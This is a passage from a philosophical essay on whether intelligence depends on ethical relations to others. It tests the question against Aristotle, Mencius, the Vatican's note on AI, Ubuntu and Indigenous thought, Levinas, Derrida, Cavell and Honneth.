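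On either reading, Aristotle makes the excellence claim. He denies the necessity claim, because he treats cleverness as a real ability that wicked people can have plenty of. In the next chapter of Book 6, he compares cleverness with the bravery or fairness that some people seem to have from birth. Children and wild animals have such traits too, but without understanding the traits can do harm, just as a strong body can stumble when it can't see. Natural bravery becomes full virtue only with practical wisdom, which in turn develops from cleverness only in someone who has virtue.

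Aristotle also says that a person with practical wisdom has all the virtues. Peter Geach, a twentieth-century philosopher who admired much of Aristotle, found this preposterous, since a man can be brave in battle and still be a drunkard. It would also mean that hardly anyone has ever been practically wise. It seems easier to defend the more modest claim that people tend to judge badly in the areas of life where they have bad habits. The drunkard is a poor judge of whether to go to a party, but he may be an excellent judge of when to retreat in battle.

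Aristotle's claim that thinking needs virtue to be at its best is also limited to practical thinking. Pleasure and pain, he says, distort judgements about what to do, but not the belief that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. The swindler could therefore be a first-rate geometer. Aristotle also ranks philosophical wisdom, the understanding of the highest and most unchanging things, above practical wisdom. He says practical wisdom is for the sake of philosophical wisdom, as medicine is for the sake of health. So he thinks the best use of the mind is to understand the world, which is closer to the accumulation view.

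### Confucius and Mencius on *zhi*

In passage 4.1 of the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings and conversations, Confucius (551–479 BC) asks how someone who chooses not to live in *ren* could have *zhi*. *Ren* is humaneness, or goodness towards others, and translators usually render *zhi* as "wisdom" or "knowledge". Commentators disagree about whether he is recommending a decent neighbourhood or a decent way of life, but either way he treats choosing against goodness as a sign of poor judgement. In the next passage he adds that a person with *ren* is at ease in it, whereas a person with *zhi* sees that it benefits him, so the wise person may have fairly self-interested reasons for being good.

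In *Analects* 12.22, a student called Fan Chi asks about *ren*, and Confucius says it is to love people. Fan Chi then asks about *zhi*, and Confucius says it is to know people. Fan Chi doesn't understand, so Confucius explains that promoting the straight over the crooked can make the crooked straight. Still confused, Fan Chi asks a fellow student, Zixia, who gives an example. When the legendary ruler Shun picked Gao Yao from the crowd and promoted him, people without *ren* kept their distance.

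The swindler knows people very well, and can probably tell the straight from the crooked better than most ministers could, since honest people make better victims. If *zhi* is only the ability to see what people are like, he has it. 12.22 rules him out only if *zhi* also includes using that knowledge as Shun did, to put good people in charge. Confucius answers the two questions separately, which suggests that loving people and knowing them are different. So 12.22 alone supports at most the purpose claim. 4.1 is stronger evidence for the excellence claim, since there someone who rejects goodness can't have *zhi*.

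Mencius, a follower of Confucius in the fourth century BC, explains where *zhi* comes from. Our main source for his thought is a book that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his disciples or their disciples probably compiled. In passage 2A6, he asks us to imagine suddenly seeing a small child about to fall into a well. Anyone would feel alarm, he says, and not because they hoped to impress their friends or feared criticism. He concludes that people have four natural feelings, each of which can grow into a virtue. In the translation in *The Book of Mencius*, concern for others is the starting point of *ren*, shame of right action, and humility of propriety, while "the sense of right and wrong is the starting point of wisdom".

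Mencius says that having these four feelings is like having four limbs, and that anyone without them would not be human. This is a necessity claim about being human, and it leaves open whether an inhuman being could be intelligent. He does not make the origin claim, because he thinks people have the four feelings by nature, although they need to cultivate them. He would probably say that the swindler was born with the same sense of right and wrong as everyone else but has neglected it, and so lacks full-grown *zhi*. Mencius therefore makes the excellence claim, provided that *zhi* is a kind of intelligence.

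In the next passage, 2A7, Mencius quotes the saying about living in *ren* while discussing how to choose a trade. An arrow-maker is by nature no crueller than an armourer, but he worries that his arrows won't hurt people, while the armourer worries that people will get hurt. Mencius concludes that a person should choose a trade carefully. He adds that nobody prevents us from living in *ren*, so failing to do so shows a lack of *zhi*. As in Aristotle's account of habit, what someone does all day changes what he wants, and he should have foreseen this. The swindler chose very badly, because his trade makes him want his victims to lose their houses.

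### Does *zhi* mean intelligence?

There are some reasons to translate *zhi* as "intelligence". The modern Chinese term for artificial intelligence, *rengong zhineng*, includes the same character, and Mencius sometimes uses the word for a skill that can go wrong. In 4B26 he complains about people with *zhi* who force things, and contrasts them with Yu, the legendary ruler who controlled the floods by letting water go where it naturally goes. Since people can misuse *zhi* in that passage, it is closer to Aristotle's cleverness than to his practical wisdom. Elsewhere the word is thoroughly moral. In 4A27 Mencius says that the core of *zhi* is to understand one's duties to parents and elder brothers and to hold fast to them, which nobody would offer as a definition of the English word "intelligence".

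The words Mencius (Mengzi in Chinese) uses for right and wrong in 2A6, *shi* and *fei*, are also broader than the English ones, because they cover true and false as well as right and wrong conduct. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi’s Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018) illustrates this with a mother teaching her toddler the names of animals. She says *shi* when the child uses the right word and *fei* when the child says *ma*, "horse", of an animal that isn't one. On this account, Mencius saw the infant's constant likes and dislikes as an early form of an ability that people keep refining as they grow up.

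Mencius's choice of a single word for both kinds of judgement doesn't prove that one ability handles both. In English we call both a mistaken sum and an act of cruelty "wrong", yet people can be good at arithmetic and still be cruel. If one ability did handle both, somebody who can't tell right from wrong would have a defect in the same faculty that tells horses from cows, and that would be a strong argument for the excellence claim. "Wisdom" is the safer translation in 2A6, because anyone who uses "intelligence" there has to argue separately that the two kinds of judgement depend on each other.

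### The Vatican on the whole person

The Catholic Church addresses intelligence explicitly in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence that two Vatican departments published in January 2025. The note contrasts two senses of the word. AI researchers define intelligence by its function, so they ask whether a system produces appropriate responses. In the Turing test, for example, a machine passes if people can't distinguish its behaviour from a human's. Human intelligence, according to the note, is "a faculty that pertains to the person in his or her entirety", and it involves the body, emotions and relationships as well as reasoning. The Vatican uses this contrast to argue that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. Whether machines can think is a separate question from whether the note describes human intelligence well.

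The note defends three of the four claims.

| Claim | What the Vatican says |
|---|---|
| Origin claim | We learn with others and through others, and people who form no relationships cannot develop their gifts. |
| Purpose claim | Human abilities come from God, who means people to use them in the service of others. |
| Excellence claim | Intelligence finds its fullest expression in dialogue, collaboration and solidarity. |

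It holds that the capacity for understanding belongs to human nature whether people use it well or badly, so it doesn't make the necessity claim about human beings. On this account, the swindler is intelligent but is misusing a gift.

Believers can say who decides what intelligence ought to serve, a question that others who think intelligence has a purpose find awkward. The Vatican thinks of intelligence as a gift that God gave for a purpose, like money a grandmother gives her grandson for books. If he gambles the money away, he has misused it, even if money has no natural purpose. Someone who doesn't believe in God needs another reason to think intelligence ought to serve a particular purpose, and evolution, as we have seen, doesn't provide one.

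The Vatican values knowledge. It quotes Aristotle's remark that all people by nature desire to know, and calls human intelligence "God's gift fashioned for the assimilation of truth". It says that intelligence is open to the true and the good in a way that goes beyond usefulness, so a mathematician doesn't need a practical reason to want to know about prime numbers. Unlike Popper, the Vatican wants somebody to take the truth in. It also ranks knowledge below charity, calling the commitment to care for one another more sublime than knowing many things, and cites St Paul, who wrote that with all knowledge and no love he would be nothing.

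Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University, writing in Commonweal in 2025, finds three parts to the argument: a broad definition of intelligence, the claim that human intelligence is embodied, and the claim that it is relational. The broad definition could make the dispute merely verbal. In the note, "rational" covers all of a person's capacities, including willing, loving, choosing and desiring, and listening to one's conscience is part of exercising intelligence. If loving is part of intelligence by definition, the swindler lacks some intelligence. But a psychologist who gives him a high score can agree that he doesn't love anybody, and would disagree with the note only about what the word "intelligence" means.

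Some of the Vatican's examples are more helpful because they describe things that people notice. A craftsman sees a form in a block of stone that others miss. A friend knows the right thing to say, which the Vatican, quoting Pope Francis, attributes to self-examination, dialogue and generous encounter. But a swindler also knows the right thing to say, because he needs people's trust to get their savings. The Vatican could answer that he pays attention only to what he can use. If a widow talks about her husband's debts, both the swindler and a friend may see that she is ashamed, but the swindler will probably stop listening if he can't use her shame. The friend keeps listening and learns things about her that neither of them expected.

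As with research, a person who attends only to what is obviously useful will miss things he needs. This gives the excellence claim some support, but attending more widely doesn't require kindness. A novelist who was coldly curious about everyone she met might learn as much about the widow as the friend does. The Vatican would say that she still lacked empathy, which it thinks includes welcoming another person's otherness as well as grasping it. This is close to the language of Emmanuel Levinas, who held that the Other can never be reduced to what I know of them. It is less clear whether the novelist lacks any understanding.

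In a 2025 essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*, the German ethicist Alexander Filipović approves of the note's picture of human beings but thinks it separates people from their tools too sharply. We always approach the true and the good through technologies and other instruments of knowledge, and these change how we see the world and ourselves. He therefore asks which relationships count, and in what way, if human intelligence is relational. An astronomer's long dependence on her telescope has shaped what she knows at least as much as some of her friendships have. If that dependence counts as a relationship too, being relational isn't enough to make intelligence ethical.

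### Ubuntu and relational ethics

Ubuntu is a southern African tradition that people often sum up in the Zulu saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". Sabelo Mhlambi applies it to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He argues that the development of AI has depended on a traditional Western view that the ability to reason makes somebody a person. On that view, a machine that reasons well starts to look like a person too. Mhlambi objects that people who regarded themselves as rational have long used this view to deny full standing to women and to those they colonised.

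Mhlambi instead proposes relationality as the mark of a person. *Research summary* (Wright, 2020) describes relationality as something people do, since a person has to make an effort to bring out the relations between humans, and being born into a family isn't enough. Mhlambi then uses the idea to explain what is wrong with some automated decisions. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center summarises his thesis as saying that the harms of AI are in essence violations of relational personhood. For example, a bank's software might turn down a woman's loan application because people with similar records have defaulted. An engineer might call this an error if she would have repaid. Mhlambi's view gives a reason to object even if the prediction is right, because the bank has treated her as data and nobody there has to answer to her.

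Mhlambi's claim is about personhood. The swindler could reason brilliantly and still fail as a person, since he treats every relationship as a way to get money. Other African philosophers have said this more directly. Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that people acquire personhood in a community and can fail to achieve it. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, likewise finds a normative conception of personhood in nearly all versions of sub-Saharan African ethics. On such a view, the ethical relation is part of being a person. To reach the necessity claim, someone would have to add that only persons are intelligent. That is doubtful, because crows and octopuses solve problems and few people think they are persons in this sense.

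Abeba Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, also sets relationality against rationality, but she draws on Black feminist thought and on embodied and enactive cognitive science, which studies minds as parts of active bodies in particular surroundings. She also says more about knowledge than Mhlambi does. In her view, Western science usually oversimplifies intelligence and behaviour by reducing something messy and changeable to a single abstract representation. *Understanding AI and power* contrasts Mhlambi, who proposes an account of what a person is, with Birhane, who wants ethics to start from the experience of the people algorithms affect most.

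She also gives evidence that researchers' measures of success reflect their values. She and her colleagues read highly cited machine-learning papers from four years between 2008 and 2019 and recorded which values the papers promoted. Of the 67 prominent values they found, performance was the most common. This shows that many researchers in the field consider performance worth pursuing, often without treating it as a choice they need to defend, though it doesn't show that the performance view is mistaken.

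Birhane gives understanding priority over prediction. For example, a lender's model might correctly predict that people in one district will miss payments. If the lender talked to them, she might learn that banks had refused to lend there for decades, which kept the district poor. She would be no more intelligent by Chen's proposed definition, which ties intelligence to accurate and useful prediction, because her predictions were already accurate. But she would understand why the pattern exists and that her own refusals help maintain it. According to *Five views on the foundations of data science*, Birhane thinks isolated, either-or choices give developers an impoverished understanding of the systems they build, and that thinking in terms of relations means seeking out other people's knowledge.

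This supports a version of the excellence claim for knowledge about society. People who never listen to those they affect will probably misunderstand what they are doing. The swindler is a difficult case because he listens to his victims for two years at a time. Birhane could reply that the swindler never lets his victims question him about what he is doing, so he can keep deceiving himself about who he is. That seems right, though a swindler whose accomplice criticised him honestly might avoid this self-deception too.

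Engineers can't yet work out what to build from either argument. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) says that writers on ubuntu and AI tend to list familiar problems, such as bias and the exclusion of African voices, and introduce ubuntu as a philosophy of interdependence, but often go little further. It asks whether ubuntu is changing how people think about AI or only giving existing ideas "a warmer cultural tone". Mhlambi's claim about personhood does differ from the usual frameworks, since it implies that some accurate and unbiased decisions are wrong.

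### Indigenous accounts of knowledge and kinship

In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues write from Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota traditions. They stress that there is no single Indigenous theory of knowledge and that none of them speaks for a community. They say their traditions share an emphasis on relationships, including those with animals, plants, rocks and wind. They quote the Blackfoot philosopher Leroy Little Bear, who says that knowledge is the relationship one has to "all my relations", meaning everything in creation. He compares the human brain to a radio stuck on one station, unable to pick up what the animals and trees are broadcasting.

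Lewis and colleagues also say that knowledge is what lets a person walk a good path through a particular territory. A hydrologist who can predict a river's floods to the hour, and uses this to drain the river, knows a great deal in the ordinary English sense. In their sense, he would be missing something, because he doesn't know how to live beside the river. This is partly a purpose claim, since knowledge is for guiding people along a good path. It also resembles the excellence claim, but unlike Aristotle, they include relationships with the land and with other species, so a man who was kind to everyone in his village could still fall short.

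In the Hawaiian author Noelani Arista's account, knowledge grows within relationships that already carry obligations. She says that each generation combines its knowledge with that of the people who came before, and Bacon would have agreed. But she judges whether things are going well by *pono*, a word for correctness and balance, which she applies to land and people together. She tells the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child from whose body grew the taro plant that feeds the Hawaiian people. He is the elder brother of a second Hāloa, who lived, so people owe taro the respect they owe family, and they avoid arguing at meals when poi, made from taro, is on the table.

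Archer Pechawis, the Cree author, translates the Cree idea of understanding as doing something with what you know. Legg and Hutter make a similar point when they deny that a library is intelligent. They don't specify what the knowledge should be used for, whereas Pechawis says that relationship is paramount. The Cree language classes things as animate or inanimate, largely regardless of how clever they are. A record player is animate but a television set is not, and some toys become animate while a child plays with them. All of these things have a place in the circle of kinship.

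Pechawis asked his dinner guests, most of them Native people from several nations, whether that circle should include AI. Most said no, some vehemently, and nobody in the story suggests using an intelligence test to decide. One guest later wrote that AI had so far been an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, immediately worked out what to call an AI that was a younger sibling or an older sister. When Pechawis asked whether he would accept one himself, Goulet said yes, but added that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

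The traditions in *Making Kin with the Machines* are hard to use as support for the claim that ethical relations are necessary for intelligence, because they give those relations a much wider role. If rocks and record players also stand in ethical relations, then standing in them can't distinguish intelligent things from everything else. It might still be necessary for intelligence, but only in the way that existing is, so these traditions are less informative about intelligence in particular.

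Suzanne Kite, the Lakota author, quotes the Dakota scholar Vine Deloria Jr., who finds it hard to see why Western people think they are so clever, since "any damn fool" can treat a living thing as a machine if he uses enough force. Deloria is attacking the performance view where it looks strongest. A man who beats a horse to make it pull a cart has reached his goal, but he didn't need much intelligence to do it. The argument works well against brute force but less well against the swindler, who never threatens anyone and has to be very perceptive.

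Lewis later helped to found Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led research programme that he and his colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper. They want to design AI from Indigenous knowledge systems, and they think mainstream research relies on a narrow, Western idea of intelligence. The name reflects their view that there are many ways of being intelligent. If so, Chen's hope of comparing all minds on one scale is misguided, and a performance measure would capture only one kind of intelligence. This pluralism is also hard to reconcile with the necessity claim, since someone who thinks there are many kinds of intelligence has little reason to insist that all of them are ethical.

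### Are these accounts of intelligence at all?

A supporter of the performance view can accept nearly everything in these traditions and still say that they describe something other than intelligence. On this view, Aristotle and Mencius describe wisdom, Mhlambi describes persons, and Little Bear describes a particular kind of knowledge. Each of these may need ethics, but intelligence is an ability that wise and foolish people, or good and bad ones, can have equally. Aristotle called this ability cleverness.

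The objection works against any attempt to draw the necessity claim from these sources, and against Mhlambi's account of personhood if somebody offers it as a definition of intelligence. Aristotle has a better defence. He classifies practical wisdom as a virtue of the thinking part of us, so he would deny that he had stopped talking about the intellect. People choose their aims at least partly by thinking, and they can choose well or badly. If a man devised ingenious ways to avoid taking medicine he needed to stay alive, most people would still call him stupid. In such cases we already judge intelligence partly by the aims it serves.

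But the man with the medicine is harming himself. People are much less ready to call somebody stupid for choosing an aim that harms others, and they may say that the swindler is no fool. To argue that the swindler is stupid too, Aristotle needs to show that he is also missing out on something good, which brings back the question of whether he would be better off with friends. If he would be, he is making the same kind of mistake as the man with the medicine.

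Someone might also reply that the objection relies on the way English separates wisdom from intelligence. Speakers of classical Chinese used *zhi* for some things we call wisdom and others we call intelligence, and our division isn't necessarily better. This is a reasonable warning against dismissing Mencius, but it doesn't establish his view. He too had to separate the *zhi* he admired from the *zhi* that forces things, so the distinction between wisdom and cleverness isn't only an English habit.

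The Vatican replies that it is talking about intelligence, and that engineers have narrowed the word. Chalmers's method would give each sense its own label. The Vatican could accept this, since it never denies that AI systems perform tasks with great skill, but it would then need to show that the broader concept covers something real that the narrower one leaves out. Its best kind of example is the friend who keeps listening to the widow, because he learns things about her that the swindler doesn't.

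Mhlambi's supporters have a different reason for refusing to keep the subjects apart. They rightly point out that people have used judgements of intelligence to decide who counts as a person, so they may think it naive to say that a test of reasoning has no bearing on anyone's standing. Adding ethics to the definition of intelligence might not help, though, because those in power could then claim that people they disliked weren't ethical enough to be intelligent. Menkiti's view faces a similar worry, since a community that decides who has achieved personhood can also decide that some people haven't. The Vatican avoids the problem by holding that human dignity doesn't depend on skills or achievements, and that an unconscious person has as much of it as anyone else.

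## Does responsibility for another person come before knowledge?

Aristotle and Mencius thought that people need good character to judge well, but neither said that a person must answer to someone else before he can know anything. Emmanuel Levinas, who was born in Lithuania, settled in France, and studied with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, came close to saying this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* records that the Nazis held him in a labour camp for captured officers and that his family in Lithuania did not survive. Since Aristotle, philosophers had called the most basic part of their subject "first philosophy", usually meaning the study of what exists, but Levinas used the term for ethics.

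He set out his argument in *Totality and Infinity* (1961) and returned to it in a short essay of 1984, "Ethics as First Philosophy", which is translated in *The Levinas Reader* (1989). He gives few examples and uses ordinary words in unusual senses, but the main steps are roughly these:

1. To know something, I bring what is foreign to me under my own categories.
2. Another person resists this, because she is always more than my idea of her.
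3. When she addresses me, she puts in question my freedom to think and do as I like.
4. Only someone whose freedom is in question has a reason to justify what he thinks.
5. Reasoning means justifying what one thinks, so reason begins in being answerable to another person.

### Knowledge and the Same

A birdwatcher sees a small brown shape in a hedge and decides that it's a wren. The shape is now something she knows about, and a little less strange. Levinas calls the world as I have arranged it "the Same". It includes my home, my possessions and my concepts, and knowledge normally enlarges it. In the 1984 essay, Levinas points out that the German word for understanding, *Auffassen*, contains the word for gripping, *Fassen*. He wants us to take the metaphor literally, because he thinks even abstract science starts from things within reach of a hand. He also recalls Aristotle's remark that a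 wise man can contemplate alone, and sees in it the ideal of a mind that nobody disturbs.

*Levinas Against the State* (Listik, Levy-Chekroun and Voskoboynik, 2025) explains the idea by comparing knowledge to food. The Same needs what is other than itself, so it consumes and digests the other. The paper connects this with the Argentine philosopher Enrique Dussel, who thought that the conquistador's "I conquer" came before Descartes's "I think". The comparison suits a colonial official who classifies a people to rule them, but not the birdwatcher, because knowing what the wren is doesn't harm it.

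Levinas partly allows for this. He distinguishes knowledge that respects the difference of what it knows from comprehension that makes the difference vanish. His French word for this comprehension is *intelligence*, but that doesn't show that he thinks intelligence is bad for other people, because later in the same book he also uses the word for the person who speaks to me. Neither use refers to the ability that psychologists test, so his claims don't apply directly to the dispute about intelligence.

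### The face

Levinas uses "face" to mean the way another person presents herself to me and exceeds my idea of her. He doesn't mean features such as the colour of her eyes, which are only more facts about her. Suppose a landlord tells his tenant that she is a troublemaker. He has put her in a category, but he has also spoken to her, and she can reply that the boiler has been broken since March. A birdwatcher may be surprised to find that the bird she called a wren is a dunnock, but the bird can't object to what she called it.

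Levinas compares this with an argument by Descartes, who noticed that we have an idea of an infinite being, although such a being would exceed what the idea contains. Descartes used this to prove that God exists. Levinas sets aside the proof but keeps the thought that a mind can be in contact with something it cannot contain. He thinks this happens whenever somebody speaks to us, and he calls the other person infinite in this sense.

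The tenant's complaint raises a question about the landlord's rights, whereas a boulder on his path would only limit what he could do. Even if he evicted or killed her, he wouldn't have answered her. Levinas says that the first word of the face is "you shall not commit murder". He knows that murder is common, but he means that her resistance is ethical, so greater force can't overcome it. If the landlord listens, he may feel ashamed, and Levinas thinks that in shame we discover that our freedom was arbitrary and needs a justification.

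In 1984 Levinas extends the question to a person's whole existence. He quotes Pascal's remark that the usurpation of the earth began with the words "my place in the sun". Someone who has never harmed anyone on purpose may still live in a house or country that others have been driven out of. Levinas thinks she has to answer for her place there before she has done anything wrong.

### Why the responsibility is asymmetrical

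If I find a stranger hungry, I can't excuse myself from feeding him by pointing out that he wouldn't have fed me. Levinas therefore calls the relation asymmetrical. I am responsible for the stranger, and whether he is responsible for me is his business. Levinas liked to quote a character in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* who says that everyone is responsible for everyone else, and he himself more than all the others.

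The claim that I am more responsible than anyone else can't be true of every person as a statement about the world, since not everybody can be the most responsible. Levinas would answer that it describes responsibility from my own point of view, and that nobody can live his own life from outside it. The asymmetry between me and a stranger doesn't depend on his being better or weaker than I am. He is above me because he can judge what I do, but he also needs something I have, which puts him below me.

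This ethics is demanding and seems to suit some people better than others. For example, a nurse whose manager keeps asking her to work double shifts probably doesn't need to hear that her responsibility has no limit.

### Couldn't failure teach us to reason?

The fourth step is the hardest to accept, because people often question their beliefs after a plan fails, without anyone reproaching them. Levinas distinguishes between discovering that you have failed and discovering that you are unworthy. If the landlord raises his rents and half his tenants leave, he will look for a better plan and learn something about the housing market, but he won't ask whether he was entitled to raise the rents. Levinas says failure makes us regret the limits of our freedom but doesn't make us question its value. He adds that we already need some knowledge of the world to notice a failure, so knowledge cannot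 begin with failure.

Knowing also requires a person to check his first impression instead of acting on it, which Levinas describes as "the attitude of a being that distrusts itself". According to EBSCO's *Totality and Infinity by E. Levinas*, Levinas thinks criticism of a person's categories must come from outside the thinking they govern, specifically from another person.

Criticism can come from the world as well as from people. A hiker whose map shows a bridge where there is only a cliff has good reason to distrust the map, even if nobody makes her ashamed of it. Popper's Crusoe, alone on his island, could still notice that his roof leaks and mend it.

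Levinas has a partial answer, based on his account of language. A fox that comes to a cliff turns back too, but for the hiker to conclude that her map is wrong, she needs the idea of how things are, as opposed to how they seem to her or to whoever drew the map. Levinas thinks we get this idea by talking. When I name a thing to somebody, I stop treating it merely as something for my own use and let them consider it too. He even says that things become objective only through communication.

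He also imagines a world in which nobody has ever spoken. Any appearance in it might be the work of a deceiver, like Descartes's evil demon, and a solitary thinker could go on doubting forever. If someone speaks to me, I can ask her what she meant, and she can explain or defend her words. Even if she lies, she gives me something to refute. The widow believes the swindler only because people normally stand behind their promises.

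This is why teaching matters so much to Levinas. Socrates compared himself to a midwife who helped people give birth to ideas they already carried. Levinas thinks a pupil taught only this way would never encounter anything new. The tenant can teach her landlord what it's like to sleep in a coat, which he wouldn't have learned by examining his own ideas. She also teaches him that his view of the house isn't the only one, and Levinas thinks reason begins with learning this.

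The argument makes it plausible that people need one another to think of a world that is the same for everyone. It is less clear that they need to be responsible for one another, since even a critic who wished Crusoe ill could have corrected him. (Philosophers who argue from the rules of discussion try to derive obligations more directly.)

### A third person makes knowledge necessary

Suppose a woman has one spare room, and a man whose house has burned down asks for it. If they were the only two people, she could simply give it to him. But a mother with a baby has lost her house too, so the woman has to compare their situations. She needs to know who has relatives nearby, how old the baby is and how long each of them would stay. If the fire destroyed forty houses, the town needs a list of empty rooms, a rule about who goes first and an official to apply it.

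Levinas says that the third party looks at me in the eyes of the Other, so whatever passes between two people concerns everybody. In *Otherwise than Being* (1974) he says that justice therefore requires us to compare people who are each incomparable, which takes calculation, laws and institutions. Knowledge therefore has a place in his philosophy, and the 1984 essay also says that responsibility doesn't deny knowledge its ability to grasp things.

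The third person also gives the nurse some relief. Her manager has a claim on her, but so do her children and colleagues, and Levinas admits that I too can be "the other of the other". A law on working hours would protect the nurse as well as her children and colleagues.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gillian Rose complained in 1992 that Levinas moves too quickly from one encounter to the whole of humanity and leaves out the social and political institutions that would connect them. The town's official would probably agree, because Levinas tells him why he needs a rule but gives him little help in choosing one.

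If Levinas means that knowledge is for treating several people justly, he is making a claim about its purpose. That claim fits the list of empty rooms much better than the study of prime numbers, because hardly anyone needs to study prime numbers to be fair.

### What does "before" mean?

Commentators disagree about what kind of theory Levinas offers, and the claim that responsibility comes before knowledge has at least three meanings. It could mean that we experience responsibility before knowledge, that responsibility makes knowledge possible, or that responsibility is more important than knowledge.

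The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Levinas mostly as describing the order in which we experience things. It says that the encounter with another person takes place at a "precognitive level", and that the other's expression affects me before I begin to reflect on it. Many people will recognise this, since we put out a hand when a stranger stumbles on the stairs before we have decided to. But a description of experience may have exceptions, and the swindler could be one if he feels nothing when the widow cries. Coming earlier also does not make something part of what follows, just as the quarrel was not part of being a bachelor. On this reading, Levinas does not support the necessity, purpose or excellence claims. He would give some support to the origin claim if infants also responded to people before they learned about things, which is a question for psychologists.

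Levinas makes a more ambitious claim when he writes that language "conditions the functioning of rational thought". By language he means a relation to another person, so on this reading nobody could reason at all unless he were answerable to someone. This claim doesn't depend on the order of our feelings. Levinas says we are free to take up our responsibility in any way we like, but not to refuse it. The swindler is therefore no counterexample, since he is still answerable to the widow whose money he takes.

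Levinas's claim that responsibility comes before knowledge would make responsibility necessary for intelligence only if intelligence consisted in giving and asking for justifications. On the performance view, it doesn't. A crow that drops stones into a tube of water to raise a piece of food within reach solves a problem without justifying anything to anyone. Legg and Hutter would count this as a sign of some intelligence, and Levinas gives no argument against doing so.

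Even in reasoning, being answerable to people is different from being responsible for them. The landlord may owe his tenant an explanation for calling her a troublemaker, but we need another argument to show that he owes her supper if she is hungry. Levinas connects the two by describing another person's face as both questioning and destitute. It is often both, but a hostile reviewer can question every line of a book without needing anything from its author.

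Finally, "first" can mean "most important", as when a hospital says that patients come first. The 1984 essay can be read this way. Levinas ends it by saying that the real question of philosophy is how being justifies itself, not why there is something rather than nothing. An astronomer who believed him would leave her telescope to help a neighbour who had fallen in the street, but she wouldn't have to change her mind about what intelligence is. To reach the purpose claim, she would also have to accept that intelligence ought to serve whatever matters most.

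Levinas switches between these meanings without saying so, and he probably intended all of them. Only the claim about what makes reason possible is about the nature of thinking, and it needs the most further argument.

### Derrida's objection

In 1964 the French philosopher Jacques Derrida published "Violence and Metaphysics", a long essay on Levinas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jacques Derrida* says that the essay shows great sympathy for Levinas's thought and some distance from it, and that it began a lifelong friendship between the two men.

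Levinas objected to Husserl's view that I understand another person as an "alter ego", another self like mine, because he thought this made her a copy of me. Derrida defends Husserl. In a passage that First Things' *Same and Other* quotes, he argues that she can't be reduced to me because she is a self and can say "I" as I do. Otherwise she would be foreign to me only as a stone is, and a stone can't command me to do anything. She has to appear to me as another self before I can owe her more than she owes me. Derrida writes that "dissymmetry itself would be impossible without this symmetry". He also points out that Levinas has to attack philosophy in its own language, and so can't avoid turning the Other into a topic.

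Levinas partly foresaw this. He grants in *Totality and Infinity* that the face is "still a thing among things" and that I can talk about the Other as a topic. But whatever I say, I say to somebody who is free to dispute it. This applies to his own book too, since he wrote it for readers who might disagree. In *Otherwise than Being* he developed this into a distinction between the saying, the act of addressing someone, and the said, what I tell them.

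This seems a good answer to the complaint about philosophical language, but it doesn't answer the point about the stone. The landlord has to recognise his tenant as a person, at least minimally, before her words can shame him. Levinas can reply that her likeness to him isn't the reason he owes her anything, and that may well be right. We need to recognise a cry for help as a cry, but we don't go to help because we recognised it correctly. Still, if recognising a person already takes intelligence, responsibility doesn't come before all intelligence. Someone who wants to keep the necessity claim would have to say that responsibility and intelligence arise together.

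### Do animals have a face?

In *Totality and Infinity*, Levinas says that hunting and killing animals don't aim at the face. He classes both activities with labour, as ways of meeting a need. But in an essay from the 1970s, he describes a stray dog called Bobby that greeted him and his fellow prisoners when they came back to the camp from work. The guards and the people they passed on the road treated the prisoners as less than human, but the dog was plainly delighted to see them.

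Asked about animals in a 1986 interview, Levinas said that we can't entirely deny that a dog has a face, though we find the face in its full sense in human beings. He said he didn't know whether a snake had one. Derrida later complained that Levinas had never let an animal put him in question, and described standing naked in front of his own cat, embarrassed that it was looking at him.

The difficulty arises because Levinas uses two ideas of what it means to have a face. One is being exposed and in need, which explains why we must not harm people or let them starve. The other is being able to ask me for my reasons, which he needs to explain how thinking begins. An adult who can speak has a face in both senses, so Levinas rarely has to choose between them. A calf that calls for its mother has one only in the first sense, as does a newborn baby. Anyone who asks whether a machine could have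 a face will have to choose which sense to use.

### Cavell on knowing and acknowledging

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell reached a milder conclusion in "Knowing and Acknowledging" (1969), starting from the sceptic's claim that I can never know that another person is in pain, because I can't feel her pain. Philosophers usually reply that we can know it well enough from her behaviour. Cavell thinks this reply overlooks that when she tells me she is in pain, she is asking for a response as well as giving me information.

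Cavell illustrates the difference between knowing and acknowledging with the example of being late. If I acknowledge that I am late, I must know it. But I can know that I am late and refuse to acknowledge it, by walking in as if nothing had happened. Acknowledgement requires me to do something, or to show something about myself, because of what I know. A lack of knowledge may be only a blank, but Cavell says that a failure to acknowledge is the presence of something, such as callousness or exhaustion.

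On this account, the swindler knows that the widow is grieving and brings her flowers, but he doesn't acknowledge her grief as something that makes a claim on him. Levinas puts the ethical relation before knowledge, whereas in Cavell's examples people already have the knowledge and owe others acknowledgement because of it. Cavell's account therefore gives no support to the necessity claim.

He may give some support to the excellence claim, because avoiding acknowledgement can lead to bad thinking. An insurance doctor who doesn't want to pay for a patient's treatment may keep ordering tests and tell himself that he still isn't sure about her pain. He is treating a demand on him as a problem about evidence. The swindler doesn't make this mistake, since he never doubts that the widow is suffering.

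### Honneth on recognition

The German philosopher Axel Honneth argues in *Reification*, based on lectures he gave in 2005, that an ethical relation to others comes before knowledge. He calls this relation recognition, and means that we are engaged with others and sympathetic to them before we observe them in a detached way. The Hungarian Marxist György Lukács had used the term "reification" for treating people, and our own abilities and feelings, as things. Honneth argues that this happens when we forget the recognition that came first. One of his examples is a tennis player so determined to win that she forgets her opponent is her best friend, for whose sake she took up the game.

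Honneth has two arguments. The first is that infants become emotionally attached to the people who look after them, and through this attachment learn to see things from another point of view. The second is conceptual and draws on Cavell. Honneth thinks we can't understand what someone means by "I'm in pain" unless we already take it as a call for some response. The first argument supports the origin claim, as far as the evidence about infants bears it out. The second would support a necessity claim, at least about understanding other people.

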